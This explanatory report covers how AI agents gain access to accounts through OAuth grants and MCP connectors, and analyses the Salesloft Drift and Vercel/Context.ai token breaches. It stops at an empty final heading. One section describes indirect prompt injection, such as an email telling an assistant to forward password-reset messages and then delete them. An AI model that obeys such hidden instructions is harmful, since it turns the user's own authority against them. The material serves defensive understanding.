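# Security risks of AI agents through their integrations: OAuth tokens, connectors and over-broad permissions

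## How an AI agent gets access: OAuth grants, tokens, scopes and connectors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a file, add a meeting or close a support ticket. Most of what an office worker would want an agent to handle is in accounts at other companies, such as Microsoft, Google or the maker of a ticketing system, so somebody has to connect the agent to those accounts before it can do much. Each connection, or integration, gives the agent standing authority over an account. That authority usually outlasts the first task and often covers more than the task needed.

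Attackers can steal the credentials that give an agent its authority or trick the agent into misusing that authority, and the agent can also misuse it by mistake. This exposure has grown quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP software kits now get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. An unknown share of those downloads comes from automated build systems, so the count is better evidence of growth than of how many agents exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that take actions.

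Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator authorize one application to act on an account in another without sharing the password. OAuth is much older than AI agents, and most of what follows would apply equally to older apps without AI, such as calendar apps.

### The authorization-code flow

For example, a support employee might want an AI assistant that their company has bought to read incoming requests, find the relevant documents, book calls and update tickets. The assistant runs on its vendor's servers, while the company keeps its mail, files and calendar with Microsoft or Google and its tickets with a separate firm.

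Without OAuth, she would have to give the assistant her passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can access everything the password protects for as long as the password works. She can't revoke one application's access without changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it.

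OAuth puts tokens in the password's place. The standard has four roles: the employee is the "resource owner", the assistant is the "client", an "authorization server" signs her in and issues tokens, and a "resource server" holds the mail. One company can run both servers. Connecting the mailbox then goes like this:

1. She clicks a button to connect her mail. The assistant sends her browser to the provider's authorization server, along with the assistant's own identifier, the permissions it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
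2. The authorization server signs her in, with a second factor if the company demands one, and shows a consent screen with the permissions and the application's publisher. The assistant never receives her password.
3. If she accepts, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code opens nothing by itself. It works once, only for this application, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
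4. The assistant's server sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity, typically with a secret that the two share.
5. The authorization server checks all of this and returns an access token, and optionally a refresh token. In Hardt's sample response the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to a request to the mail API, the interface through which programs use the mail service. The resource server checks the token and returns the messages.
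7. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

The code in steps 3 and 4 lets the tokens travel directly between two servers instead of through her browser, where they could leak. It also lets the authorization server check which application is requesting the tokens.

Step 7 matters most for security because the employee takes no part in it. The exchange works even if she is asleep, on holiday or no longer with the company. The one built-in limit is that a refresh token can only yield access tokens with the same permissions as before or fewer.

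She repeats the procedure for files, calendar and tickets, though not always in full. A single Google access token can cover several APIs, according to Google's developer guide. Microsoft ties a refresh token to a user and an application but not to a particular service, so the application can use one refresh token to get access tokens for mail, files and calendar, wherever it has permission. This is convenient for the vendor, but it also makes a copied token useful across all those services.

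### Scopes, and who gives consent

The permissions in step 1 are called scopes. The account provider decides which scopes exist and what each one covers, and the assistant's developers choose from that list. The standard doesn't require scopes to be narrow. If a mail provider offers "read all mail" and nothing narrower, an assistant that needs one folder has to ask for the whole mailbox.

The wording on the consent screen doesn't help much either. According to a contributed article in The Hacker News promoting Reco, which sells software that monitors such permissions, "Read your mail" covers every message, attachment and shared thread the user can open, and "Access files when you're not present" means a long-lived token. The article is promotional, but its reading of both phrases is fair.

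Google advises developers to request each scope when the app needs it. For example, an app that can save events to a calendar should request calendar access when the user presses the button to save one. A conventional app can follow this advice easily because its developers know in advance what buttons it will have. An assistant that accepts any request in plain language has no such buttons, so its developers are tempted to request every scope at installation. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the MCP project, says that OAuth deployments were often designed for fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time, cross several systems and need further privileges along the way.

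Once the employee accepts, Microsoft records her consent and doesn't ask for it again at later sign-ins. That record is the grant, which is the permission an application holds on an account from consent until revocation or expiry. Individual tokens are issued and expire while the grant remains in place.

Whether she can accept depends on her employer. According to Microsoft's overview of permissions, an ordinary user can consent for her own data, but some permissions need an administrator, and the organisation's policy can further limit what users may accept. When an administrator accepts for the organisation, the application gets access on behalf of the entire tenant, which is the organisation's whole space in Microsoft's cloud. An administrator's consent can therefore expose what everyone in the organisation can reach, rather than only what one employee can, though someone responsible for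 security has presumably looked at the request.

Microsoft has been moving consent decisions from users to administrators. In June 2025 it announced that users could no longer, by default, give third-party applications access to their files and sites. *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* extended the rule to mail and chat content from late October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) added further mail-related permissions from June 2026. These defaults are sensible, but they do not replace an organisation's own consent policies. The 2026 notice also leaves existing consents in place, so an assistant that an employee connected to her mailbox in 2024 keeps its grant.

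Whose identity the assistant uses is a separate choice from who consents, though the two are easily confused. Microsoft calls the options delegated access and app-only access. With delegated access, the assistant acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can reach only the items that both the application's scopes and the user's own rights allow. With app-only access, the application acts under its own identity without a user, so no user's rights limit what it can reach.

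In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission Files.Read.All can read the files that the employee it acts for can personally open, while an application with the app-only permission of the same name can read every file in the tenant. Generally, only an administrator can approve the app-only version. Google's counterpart to app-only access is the service account, which belongs to an application instead of a person and doesn't show any user a consent screen.

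Delegated access suits the office assistant better because the assistant works for one person at a time. A nightly job that sorts the whole company's tickets has more reason to run under its own identity. But delegated access can still be broad. In many companies, an ordinary employee can open thousands of documents she doesn't know exist, and the assistant can search all of them.

### Connectors, MCP servers and where the tokens sit

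Besides a token, an agent needs a connector, the software that links it to an outside service and presents that service's functions as tools the language model can call. The connector gives the model a description of each tool, such as "search messages" with a field for the search words. The model produces a structured call, the surrounding program runs it, and the connector attaches the token and sends the request to the API. The result goes back into the model's input, where it may influence the next call.

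Surapani and colleagues point out how many parties this involves. The employee asked for the task, the model chose the action, other software holds the credential, and the ticketing service receives the request. In older applications, the first three were more or less the same.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connector. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application the employee uses is the host, and the connectors are servers. The host creates one client for each server, and the documentation makes that client responsible for keeping its server separate from the others. A server can offer tools, data and ready-made prompts, and it can run on the employee's own machine or on the internet. A ticketing firm can therefore publish one MCP server that any agent vendor can connect to.

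The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional. If a remote server uses it, the connection should follow an OAuth-based flow. The July 2026 version requires the authorization server to implement OAuth 2.1, a consolidated revision of the 2012 OAuth standard. A server that runs locally and communicates with the host over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, which in practice means from settings on the employee's computer.

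A token for the employee's mailbox may be stored in several places. With the vendor-hosted assistant, the tokens sit on the vendor's servers. Hardt describes this as the normal arrangement for web applications and says the account's owner can't access the tokens there. The vendor holds tokens for every employee of every customer, so a single break-in can expose them all. With a local connector, the tokens sit on her laptop. A thief gets only one person's access at a time, but the tokens are only as well protected as the laptop. A third company may also run the MCP server for the ticketing system. In that case the assistant holds a token for the server, the server holds another for the tickets, and the employee has probably never heard of the company that runs it.

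A refresh token stolen from a vendor doesn't automatically work for the thief. The authorization server ties it to one application, and an application that has a secret must present it at each refresh. A thief who also stole the secret can use the token until the vendor changes the secret. Hardt gives this change as a way to recover from a breach, because it makes all the stolen refresh tokens useless at once. Access tokens commonly lack this protection, so whoever holds one can use it until it expires, though newer standards can tie a token to its rightful holder.

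### Why a new password may leave the grant working

If the employee suspects that something is wrong and changes her password, this may not shut out the assistant or a thief who has the assistant's tokens. The outcome depends on the provider and on some small details.

According to Microsoft's table of which events revoke which tokens, a token that belongs to an application with its own secret, such as a vendor-hosted assistant, stays valid when the user's password expires or the user changes it or resets it through self-service. A password reset by an administrator revokes the token if it is done in the Microsoft Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not if it is done in the Azure portal. Explicit revocation by the user or an administrator reliably ends the token.

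Token expiry doesn't limit access much either. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for this kind of application, but each use returns a new one, so an assistant that checks mail every morning may never reach the limit. Microsoft doesn't revoke the old refresh token when it issues the new one, so a stolen copy can keep working alongside the original.

Google is stricter about mail. Under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password revokes both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes, except scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform. A grant with only the calendar scope survives the change, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from Nylas, which builds mail and calendar integrations. If the assistant holds mail and calendar under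 separate grants, the employee sees her mail connection break, reasonably concludes that the password change worked, and leaves the calendar connection running. A developer-forum thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes an older version of Google's rules under which a token also stops working after six months without use, so that limit wouldn't affect an assistant in daily use.

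Multi-factor login, where the user confirms a sign-in with a phone or a hardware key, protects only the sign-in. The tokens come afterwards, and the refresh exchange doesn't require a second factor because no user is present to supply one.

An attacker can get tokens by having the victim log in. The article in The Hacker News describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that appeared in February 2026 and used a variant of OAuth designed for devices such as televisions. In this variant, the device displays a short code, and the user enters it on the provider's website on another machine and signs in there. The device then collects its tokens. The criminals started this procedure and sent the code to their targets. The targets entered it on Microsoft's genuine page and completed their second factor, which approved the criminals' access to mail, files, calendar and contacts. The article reports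 that the service hit more than 340 organisations in five weeks. It gives no source for the number, and the company behind the article profits from alarm about this subject, but the mechanism is consistent with Google's documentation of the same flow.

The article's claim that the stolen tokens survived password resets needs a qualification. According to Microsoft's table, a token held by an application without a secret stops working when the user's password is changed or reset, if the user signed in with that password. If the user signed in another way, the token survives the user's own password change. A security team that relies on resets is therefore depending on how the user signed in, which it may not know.

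### Theft, misdirection and error

A connected assistant can do harm in three ways, and they call for different defences.

In the first kind of attack, someone steals the token and sends requests from their own machine, which the provider answers because the token is valid. The attack doesn't depend on a language model, so it would work the same against any application that stores tokens. Short token lifetimes, revoking the token and changing the application secret all help.

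The second way is to misdirect the agent without taking its token. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of text, not OAuth tokens), and models can't reliably judge which instructions matter by where they came from. His example is an email telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. An attacker needs only the employee's email address to send it, not a password or an OAuth token.

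Security engineers have an older name for the general pattern, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Here, an attacker who can't open an employee's files gets the assistant to open them. The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists the confused deputy first among its attacks, in connection with MCP servers that act as proxies for other services. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection itself as a confused-deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the human user's authority. They observe that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

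OAuth can't catch the attack because the mail server checks whether the token is valid and whether its scopes cover the operation, and both checks pass. The server has no information about why the assistant made the call, and the log shows an approved application doing something it had permission to do.

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", a misdirected agent can be used for data theft if it has access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and some means of sending data out. The office assistant has all three, since it can read the company's files, takes in mail and tickets that strangers write, and can send replies. A mailbox alone is enough if the assistant can both read and send mail. Outbound channels are the hardest to eliminate, since Willison counts even loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. In both cases, the address can contain stolen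 text.

Vendors have patched many attacks of this type, but according to Willison they usually did so by blocking the specific route the data took out, which left the model as easy to trick as before. He also scorns filters that are claimed to catch 95% of injections, since an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. He advises people who combine tools from different makers, as MCP encourages, to avoid having all three ingredients together. That advice is sound but hard to follow, because an assistant that can't read strangers' mail or can't send anything lacks features the company bought it for. The problem is still current, and Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a piece on ChatGPT Work, a product OpenAI announced in July 2026.

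The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant with permission to delete files or close tickets can do damage on a stranger's instructions without sending data anywhere.

The third way needs no attacker. The employee asks the assistant to clear out duplicate tickets, and the model misjudges which tickets are duplicates, or picks the right operation and applies it to the wrong queue. Neither revoking tokens sooner nor perfectly filtering hostile text would have prevented this. The damage depends largely on the scopes. An assistant that can only read tickets gives the employee a wrong answer, while one that can delete them erases customers' open requests.

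## Salesloft Drift, 2025: tokens stolen from one chat-agent vendor

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pick out likely buyers. Salesloft, a sales-software company in Atlanta, bought it in 2024. Sales teams want those conversations in their own records, so many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer lists, pending deals and support requests. Drift also connected to other services, and CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* counts 58 outside tools in Salesloft's integration guide. Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services for which tokens were stolen.

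In August 2025 an attacker used Drift's tokens to copy data out of Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker sent queries directly to Salesforce with the tokens attached, and Salesforce returned data as it would have for Drift. The attack didn't involve manipulating a language model through chat or hidden instructions.

### How the attacker got the tokens

According to Salesloft's posts on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access from March to June 2025 to the company's GitHub account, where it kept source code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

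Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to a later summary of Mandiant's findings, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, and the attacker used GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's password, to look around and list secrets. The attacker also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts.

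Those secrets would be an obvious route from GitHub into AWS, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed that the attacker used them or explained how the attacker got the GitHub credentials. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Sam Curry, the security chief of Zscaler, a security company that lost data, said he didn't know how the tokens got out. He added that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others, which suggests that these questionnaires are a weak test of a vendor's security.

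Some accounts of the breach include phishing. ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records* describes a combination of social engineering and "malicious OAuth tokens", which seems to mix two campaigns that hit Salesforce customers in the same months. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) separates them, using Google's labels for the two unidentified groups. UNC6040 phoned employees, pretended to be IT support and talked them into approving a malicious app. UNC6395 used tokens that Salesforce had issued to the real Drift app.

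Salesloft's description of the breach is consistent with the FBI's. The tokens were genuine, and the attacker didn't have to deceive anyone at the customer companies. The Vercel breach of 2026 started with one employee's consent to a new tool, but this theft did not. The attacker may still have used phishing to get the GitHub access, since Salesloft hasn't said how that happened.

The attacker's identity is also unsettled. Members of a Telegram channel claimed the theft, but a Google analyst told Krebs on Security in early September 2025 that no compelling evidence linked the theft to ShinyHunters, the extortion group behind many such claims, or to any other known group. The figure of 1.5 billion records comes from people claiming to be the attackers, who have a reason to inflate it.

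### What the attacker did inside Salesforce

The main public record of the campaign is an advisory from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attacker queried four kinds of record: Accounts (customer companies), Opportunities (possible deals), Users (people with a Salesforce login) and Cases (support requests). The published queries count each kind of record, then fetch details of active users, then retrieve up to 10,000 cases at a time.

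Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published a log of the attack on its Salesforce account. The attacker logged in with Drift's credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and one second later requested a list of every type of object in the account. On 13 August the attacker looked up how case records were structured and ran a first broad query on them. On 14 August the attacker counted accounts, contacts and users, checked that this was a live system rather than a test copy, and found out how many requests Salesforce would allow.

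After nearly two days without activity, the attacker returned on 16 August to count Cloudflare's support cases. On 17 August, they started a bulk export from a new IP address at 11:11:56. The export took a little over three minutes and contained the text of the cases but no attachments. Less than half a minute after it finished, the attacker deleted the export job. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other logs, and Google likewise found that deleting jobs hadn't affected the logs.

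David Bradbury, the security chief of the login and identity software company Okta, guessed from Okta's logs that one large script had hit all the customers at once. But Okta blocked the attempts it saw, so its logs would show only the first step. Cloudflare's log suggests that the attacker worked more patiently. The attacker probably still scripted parts of the attack, because the query for user details in that log is almost identical to the one Google published.

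The attacker was in Cloudflare's account on and off for five days, longer than access tokens usually last. The attacker may have used stolen refresh tokens along with the matching application secret, or may have kept going back to Drift's systems for new access tokens. In early September, Salesloft said it had changed the client keys it managed for OAuth connections, and that this had invalidated all the affected tokens.

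### Secrets pasted into support cases

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials rather than business contacts. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Identifiers for long-term AWS keys begin with AKIA, so a plain text search can easily find them among millions of lines.

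Credentials can end up in support records when customers ask for help. Suppose a Cloudflare customer can't get a command to work, so she pastes it into a support request, including the API token it contains. Cloudflare closes the case, but the text stays in Salesforce and the token still works. Anyone who can read the case can now use the token to act on her Cloudflare account, within the token's permissions. She may never have heard of Drift, which had no permission on her account.

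Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for secrets in support cases, but when it searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, urged its customers to change any credentials they had shared in a support case. Brightcove's *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025) gave the same advice and said the exposed information might include client secrets, API tokens and passwords. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed that the data held victims' secrets, according to AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025).

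There is less evidence about what the attacker did with these secrets. Cloudflare recorded one attempt to use a token, on 9 August, three days before the first login to its Salesforce account. The attacker tried to check whether a Cloudflare customer's API token worked, but it was invalid. The attacker used TruffleHog, an open-source tool for finding secrets, which Google also recommends to victims who want to know what they lost. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but suggests another Drift customer as one possible source. If that is right, the attacker was already trying to get into one company's systems using another company's records on the second day of the campaign.

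A company can reduce this risk by scanning incoming support requests for keys and deleting any keys it finds, without changing any integration. That would have protected the customers' other systems even if Drift's permissions had stayed the same.

### Drift Email and the count of 700

The incident also affected customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce, although Salesloft at first said it hadn't. On 28 August Google updated its advisory to report that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company. Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

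Elastic, a search-software company, investigated on its own and found one mailbox exposed through Drift Email, although its Salesforce records were unaffected and nobody had notified it of any impact. If it had relied on Salesloft's first, uncorrected statement, it would have had no reason to look.

Google said it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025). This became the usual figure for the size of the campaign, and The Record's *Salesloft* reported it as at least 700 victims. Salesforce, however, said the incident affected only a small number of customers, according to Paganini's *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (2025). By late September, nearly 40 companies had disclosed that they were affected, more than 20 of them security vendors, according to CyberScoop.

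These numbers measure different things. Okta was targeted but lost nothing, so a count of targets is larger than a count of thefts. Some companies that lost data may also not have disclosed it. Google kept the same estimate when it widened its warning to all of Drift's integrations, so the 700 may leave out organisations exposed only through other services. The evidence supports only "over 700 potentially affected", and the number that lost data isn't public.

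### The order of revocations

The companies involved closed off the access in stages over about two weeks:

- On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens between Drift and Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect.
- On 23 August Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare. Two days later Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account in its Salesforce system and revoked the associated client ID and secrets.
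- By 28 August Google had revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the link between Drift and Workspace. Salesforce had disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, its marketing product, and soon cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution.
- On 5 September Salesloft took Drift offline altogether. Salesforce restored the other Salesloft integrations on 7 September, and Drift itself came back on 16 September.

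The first revocation ended the attacker's access to Salesforce through Drift, according to the FBI, but the attacker had stolen Cloudflare's data three days earlier. Zscaler revoked its own token as soon as it got a warning, but Curry said that "it didn't really matter by that point". The mail tokens stayed valid even longer. The attacker used them on 9 August, and Google revoked them nearly three weeks later.

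The notice of 20 August also told customers little. It mentioned a security issue in Drift but, as Krebs on Security points out, didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. An administrator who followed it would have disconnected Drift, reconnected it and gone back to work. Asking customers to do this was risky, because it gave Drift new tokens before anyone had established how the old ones had leaked, and Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September. The new tokens may have been safe, since Salesloft reported no sign of continuing malicious activity after the first revocation.

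Salesloft could handle the OAuth connections centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed credentials that the customer creates and pastes in. Salesloft couldn't cancel these keys, so it asked customers to revoke each one at the service that issued it. The Composio breach of 2026 shows further limits of revocation.

### Which narrower permissions would have reduced the loss

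Cloudflare's log shows that Drift's permissions in the company's Salesforce system were enough to list every object type, count accounts and users, and export the text of support cases in bulk. Neither the log nor Google's advisory lists the exact permissions. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. A chat agent with that job has to create records and perhaps check whether a visitor is already a customer, but it's hard to see why it would need to read every support case.

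Salesforce administrators can limit which types of record and which fields an integration's user account may read. If Drift's account at Cloudflare had been able to create cases but not read old ones, the attacker could not have used the stolen token to read the case text that contained the 104 API tokens. Of the possible restrictions, this one would have made the biggest difference to Cloudflare, which lost only case text. It would have helped less at companies that mainly lost names, job titles and phone numbers, since a sales chatbot plausibly needs at least some contact details.

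Drift Email's tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone had connected, so Elastic's exposure was one account. Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025) reports that the security company used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so there was no Salesforce token to steal.

Restricting where a token works can help even if its scopes are too broad. The attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed, because Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's requests only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control. Okta has products to sell, but this setting is a Salesforce feature, and the failed attempts are good evidence that it worked. According to Okta's follow-up, *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift had published its address ranges before the attack, so other customers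 could have done the same. The follow-up also describes a similar theft of tokens in October 2025 from Gainsight, which makes customer-management software. Okta says it escaped that attack too.

Few companies use address restrictions because they take so much work. Bradbury speaks of days and weeks of testing, and each vendor has to cooperate. The restrictions also might not have stopped this attacker, who had been inside Drift's own AWS environment, because requests sent from there might well have come from an approved address.

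Bradbury would prefer tokens that work only with a cryptographic key held by the legitimate application, using the Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard. Okta sells support for DPoP. It would have stopped an attacker who had copied only the tokens, but this attacker also copied secrets from Salesloft's systems, so DPoP's effect here would have depended largely on where Drift kept the key.

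Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025, for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The attacker used the token during that time. Mandiant found another victim that may also have been a former customer. Sophos reported that Secureworks, another security company, had shut down its Drift account and all associated integrations in April, four months before the thefts began.

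## Vercel and Context.ai, 2026: one employee's consent to an AI tool

Vercel hosts websites and web applications and maintains Next.js, a popular open-source toolkit for building them. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read keys and other settings belonging to some of its customers. The attacker got in through an AI tool that one Vercel employee had connected to a work account. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, which made the tool, whereas the companies hit through Drift had chosen Drift as a supplier.

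### From Context.ai's servers to Vercel's customers

In June 2025 Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a workspace where AI agents help people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Anyone could sign up without a sales process. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), one feature let the agents act in a user's other applications, using OAuth tokens that Context.ai held.

In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the AWS environment behind the product. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the product. The shutdown would not have cancelled any OAuth tokens the intruder had already copied, and Context.ai concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some users' tokens.

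One of those tokens was for the Google Workspace account of a Vercel employee. Vercel (2026) describes what the attacker did next:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. Through that account, the attacker got into the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
3. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment and through further internal systems.
4. The attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted the ones that customers hadn't marked "sensitive".

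The first two steps are the least well explained. An OAuth token normally covers only its scopes and doesn't sign anyone in to the whole account. If this token covered mail, the attacker could have read sign-in links or password-reset messages sent to the employee, but that is a guess. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the attacker could also have got from the Google account into Vercel's systems through single sign-on, passwords found in mail or files, or another connected tool. Vercel hasn't said which route the attacker used, and it declined to answer reporters' questions, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

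The fourth step depended on a confusing label. A website's environment variables often include its database password or the key to its payment service. A developer on Vercel could mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody could read its value back. This option was off by default. A "non-sensitive" variable was therefore often one that nobody had marked, and it could easily contain a company's most valuable key. Vercel has found no evidence that the attacker read any variables marked sensitive.

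Accounts differ on whether Vercel encrypted the variables not marked "sensitive". Trend Micro lists them as unencrypted in storage, but also reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said Vercel encrypts all of them. Vercel's own account fits Rauch's statement better, because it says the attacker decrypted the values. The encryption didn't help much, because Vercel's systems would decrypt these values for anyone with the right access. On 20 April Vercel said it was making "sensitive" the default for new variables, according to The Hacker News (2026).

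Customers had to change each password or key at the service that accepts it, then redeploy their sites, since existing deployments keep using the old value. Vercel warned them that deleting their Vercel projects wouldn't fix the problem, because a stolen database password would still open the database.

### Confirmed facts and the seller's claims

How the attacker got into Context.ai is uncertain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the intrusion to a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In February, malware called Lumma Stealer copied the employee's logins for Google Workspace, the database service Supabase and other tools. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such infections, considers the link "highly probable" because this is the only infection it has on record for Context.ai and it happened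 about a month before the incident.

That evidence is circumstantial. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai didn't mention malware in its statement of 19 April. Hudson Rock also emphasizes that the infected employee could open settings pages on Vercel. Those pages belonged to Context.ai's own project, so they could have exposed Context.ai's secrets but wouldn't have given access to Vercel's internal systems.

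Trend Micro estimates that the attack lasted about two months, starting in February 2026. Its analysis as first published on 20 April wrongly gave 22 months, because it dated the compromise of Context.ai's app to June 2024 and marked that date as confirmed by Rauch. Trend Micro corrected the estimate the next day, citing Context.ai's bulletin. The later date is much more plausible, because Context.ai didn't release the Office Suite until June 2025 and so had no tokens from the suite's users to lose in 2024.

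Even the two-month figure counts from the unproven malware infection. Context.ai found its intruder in March, at most seven weeks before Vercel's disclosure on 19 April. Vercel hasn't published how long the attacker was in its systems.

Vercel hasn't published the number of affected customers either. It first notified a "limited subset" of customers, then found a small number of additional compromised accounts when it searched its logs more widely. The same search turned up other customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this incident or to Vercel's systems. According to Vercel's bulletin, the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

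Someone using the name ShinyHunters offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data, including access keys, source code and databases. Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* reports that a sample contained details of 580 employee accounts, but that nobody had verified it. The Hacker News gives the asking price as $2 million, while The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* describes the same sum as a ransom demand. The actual ShinyHunters group denied involvement. Google's Austin Larsen, a lead author of the company's advisory on the Drift thefts, thought the seller was probably an imposter.

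The seller may have had real data, but Vercel has confirmed only the theft of environment variables. The seller's most serious claim was to have tokens for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. An attacker might have been able to use those tokens to add malicious code to Next.js and, through it, to a huge number of websites. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

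Someone may have obtained a customer's key before Vercel's announcement. One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, wrote that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key he had kept only in Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single unverified report, and it doesn't show when Vercel learned of the breach.

Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers, because they moved so fast and knew Vercel's systems so well. He may be right, but he hasn't published any evidence, and ordinary scripts can also list variables quickly.

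### How one person could expose the company

According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the employee signed up with a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Context.ai hasn't published which scopes "Allow All" covered. The Hacker News reports that Context.ai's Chrome extension had a second grant that let it read the user's Google Drive files, and that Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March for reasons that are still unclear.

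The employee consented as an individual, so the token gave access only to what that employee could access. Push Security (2026), which sells browser-security software, points out that this is usually more than people think. With Google's broadest Drive scope, one employee can let a third-party app read and change everything they can see, including shared drives and colleagues' documents, without asking those colleagues.

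The damage at Vercel also went beyond Google's services. The attacker went from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account, then to internal systems, and reached customers' environment variables. No Google consent screen could have listed these among its permissions, because Google doesn't hold them. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) applies the clean source principle to this case, a security rule that a resource is only as secure as everything that has control over it. By that rule, Vercel's security depended partly on Context.ai's servers from the moment the employee consented.

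The employee only had to click through a sign-up page, and no one else at Vercel had to approve the tool. When a company buys software, someone usually signs a contract and may send the vendor a security questionnaire. Without that process, Context.ai had no obvious contact at Vercel when it found the intruder, though it hadn't yet noticed that the tokens had been stolen.

CyberScoop reports that each company partly blamed the other. Context.ai lost the tokens and took weeks to realise it, so it bears more responsibility for the theft. But Vercel, unlike Context.ai, could control which outside apps Vercel's staff were able to connect.

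### What administrator approval would have changed

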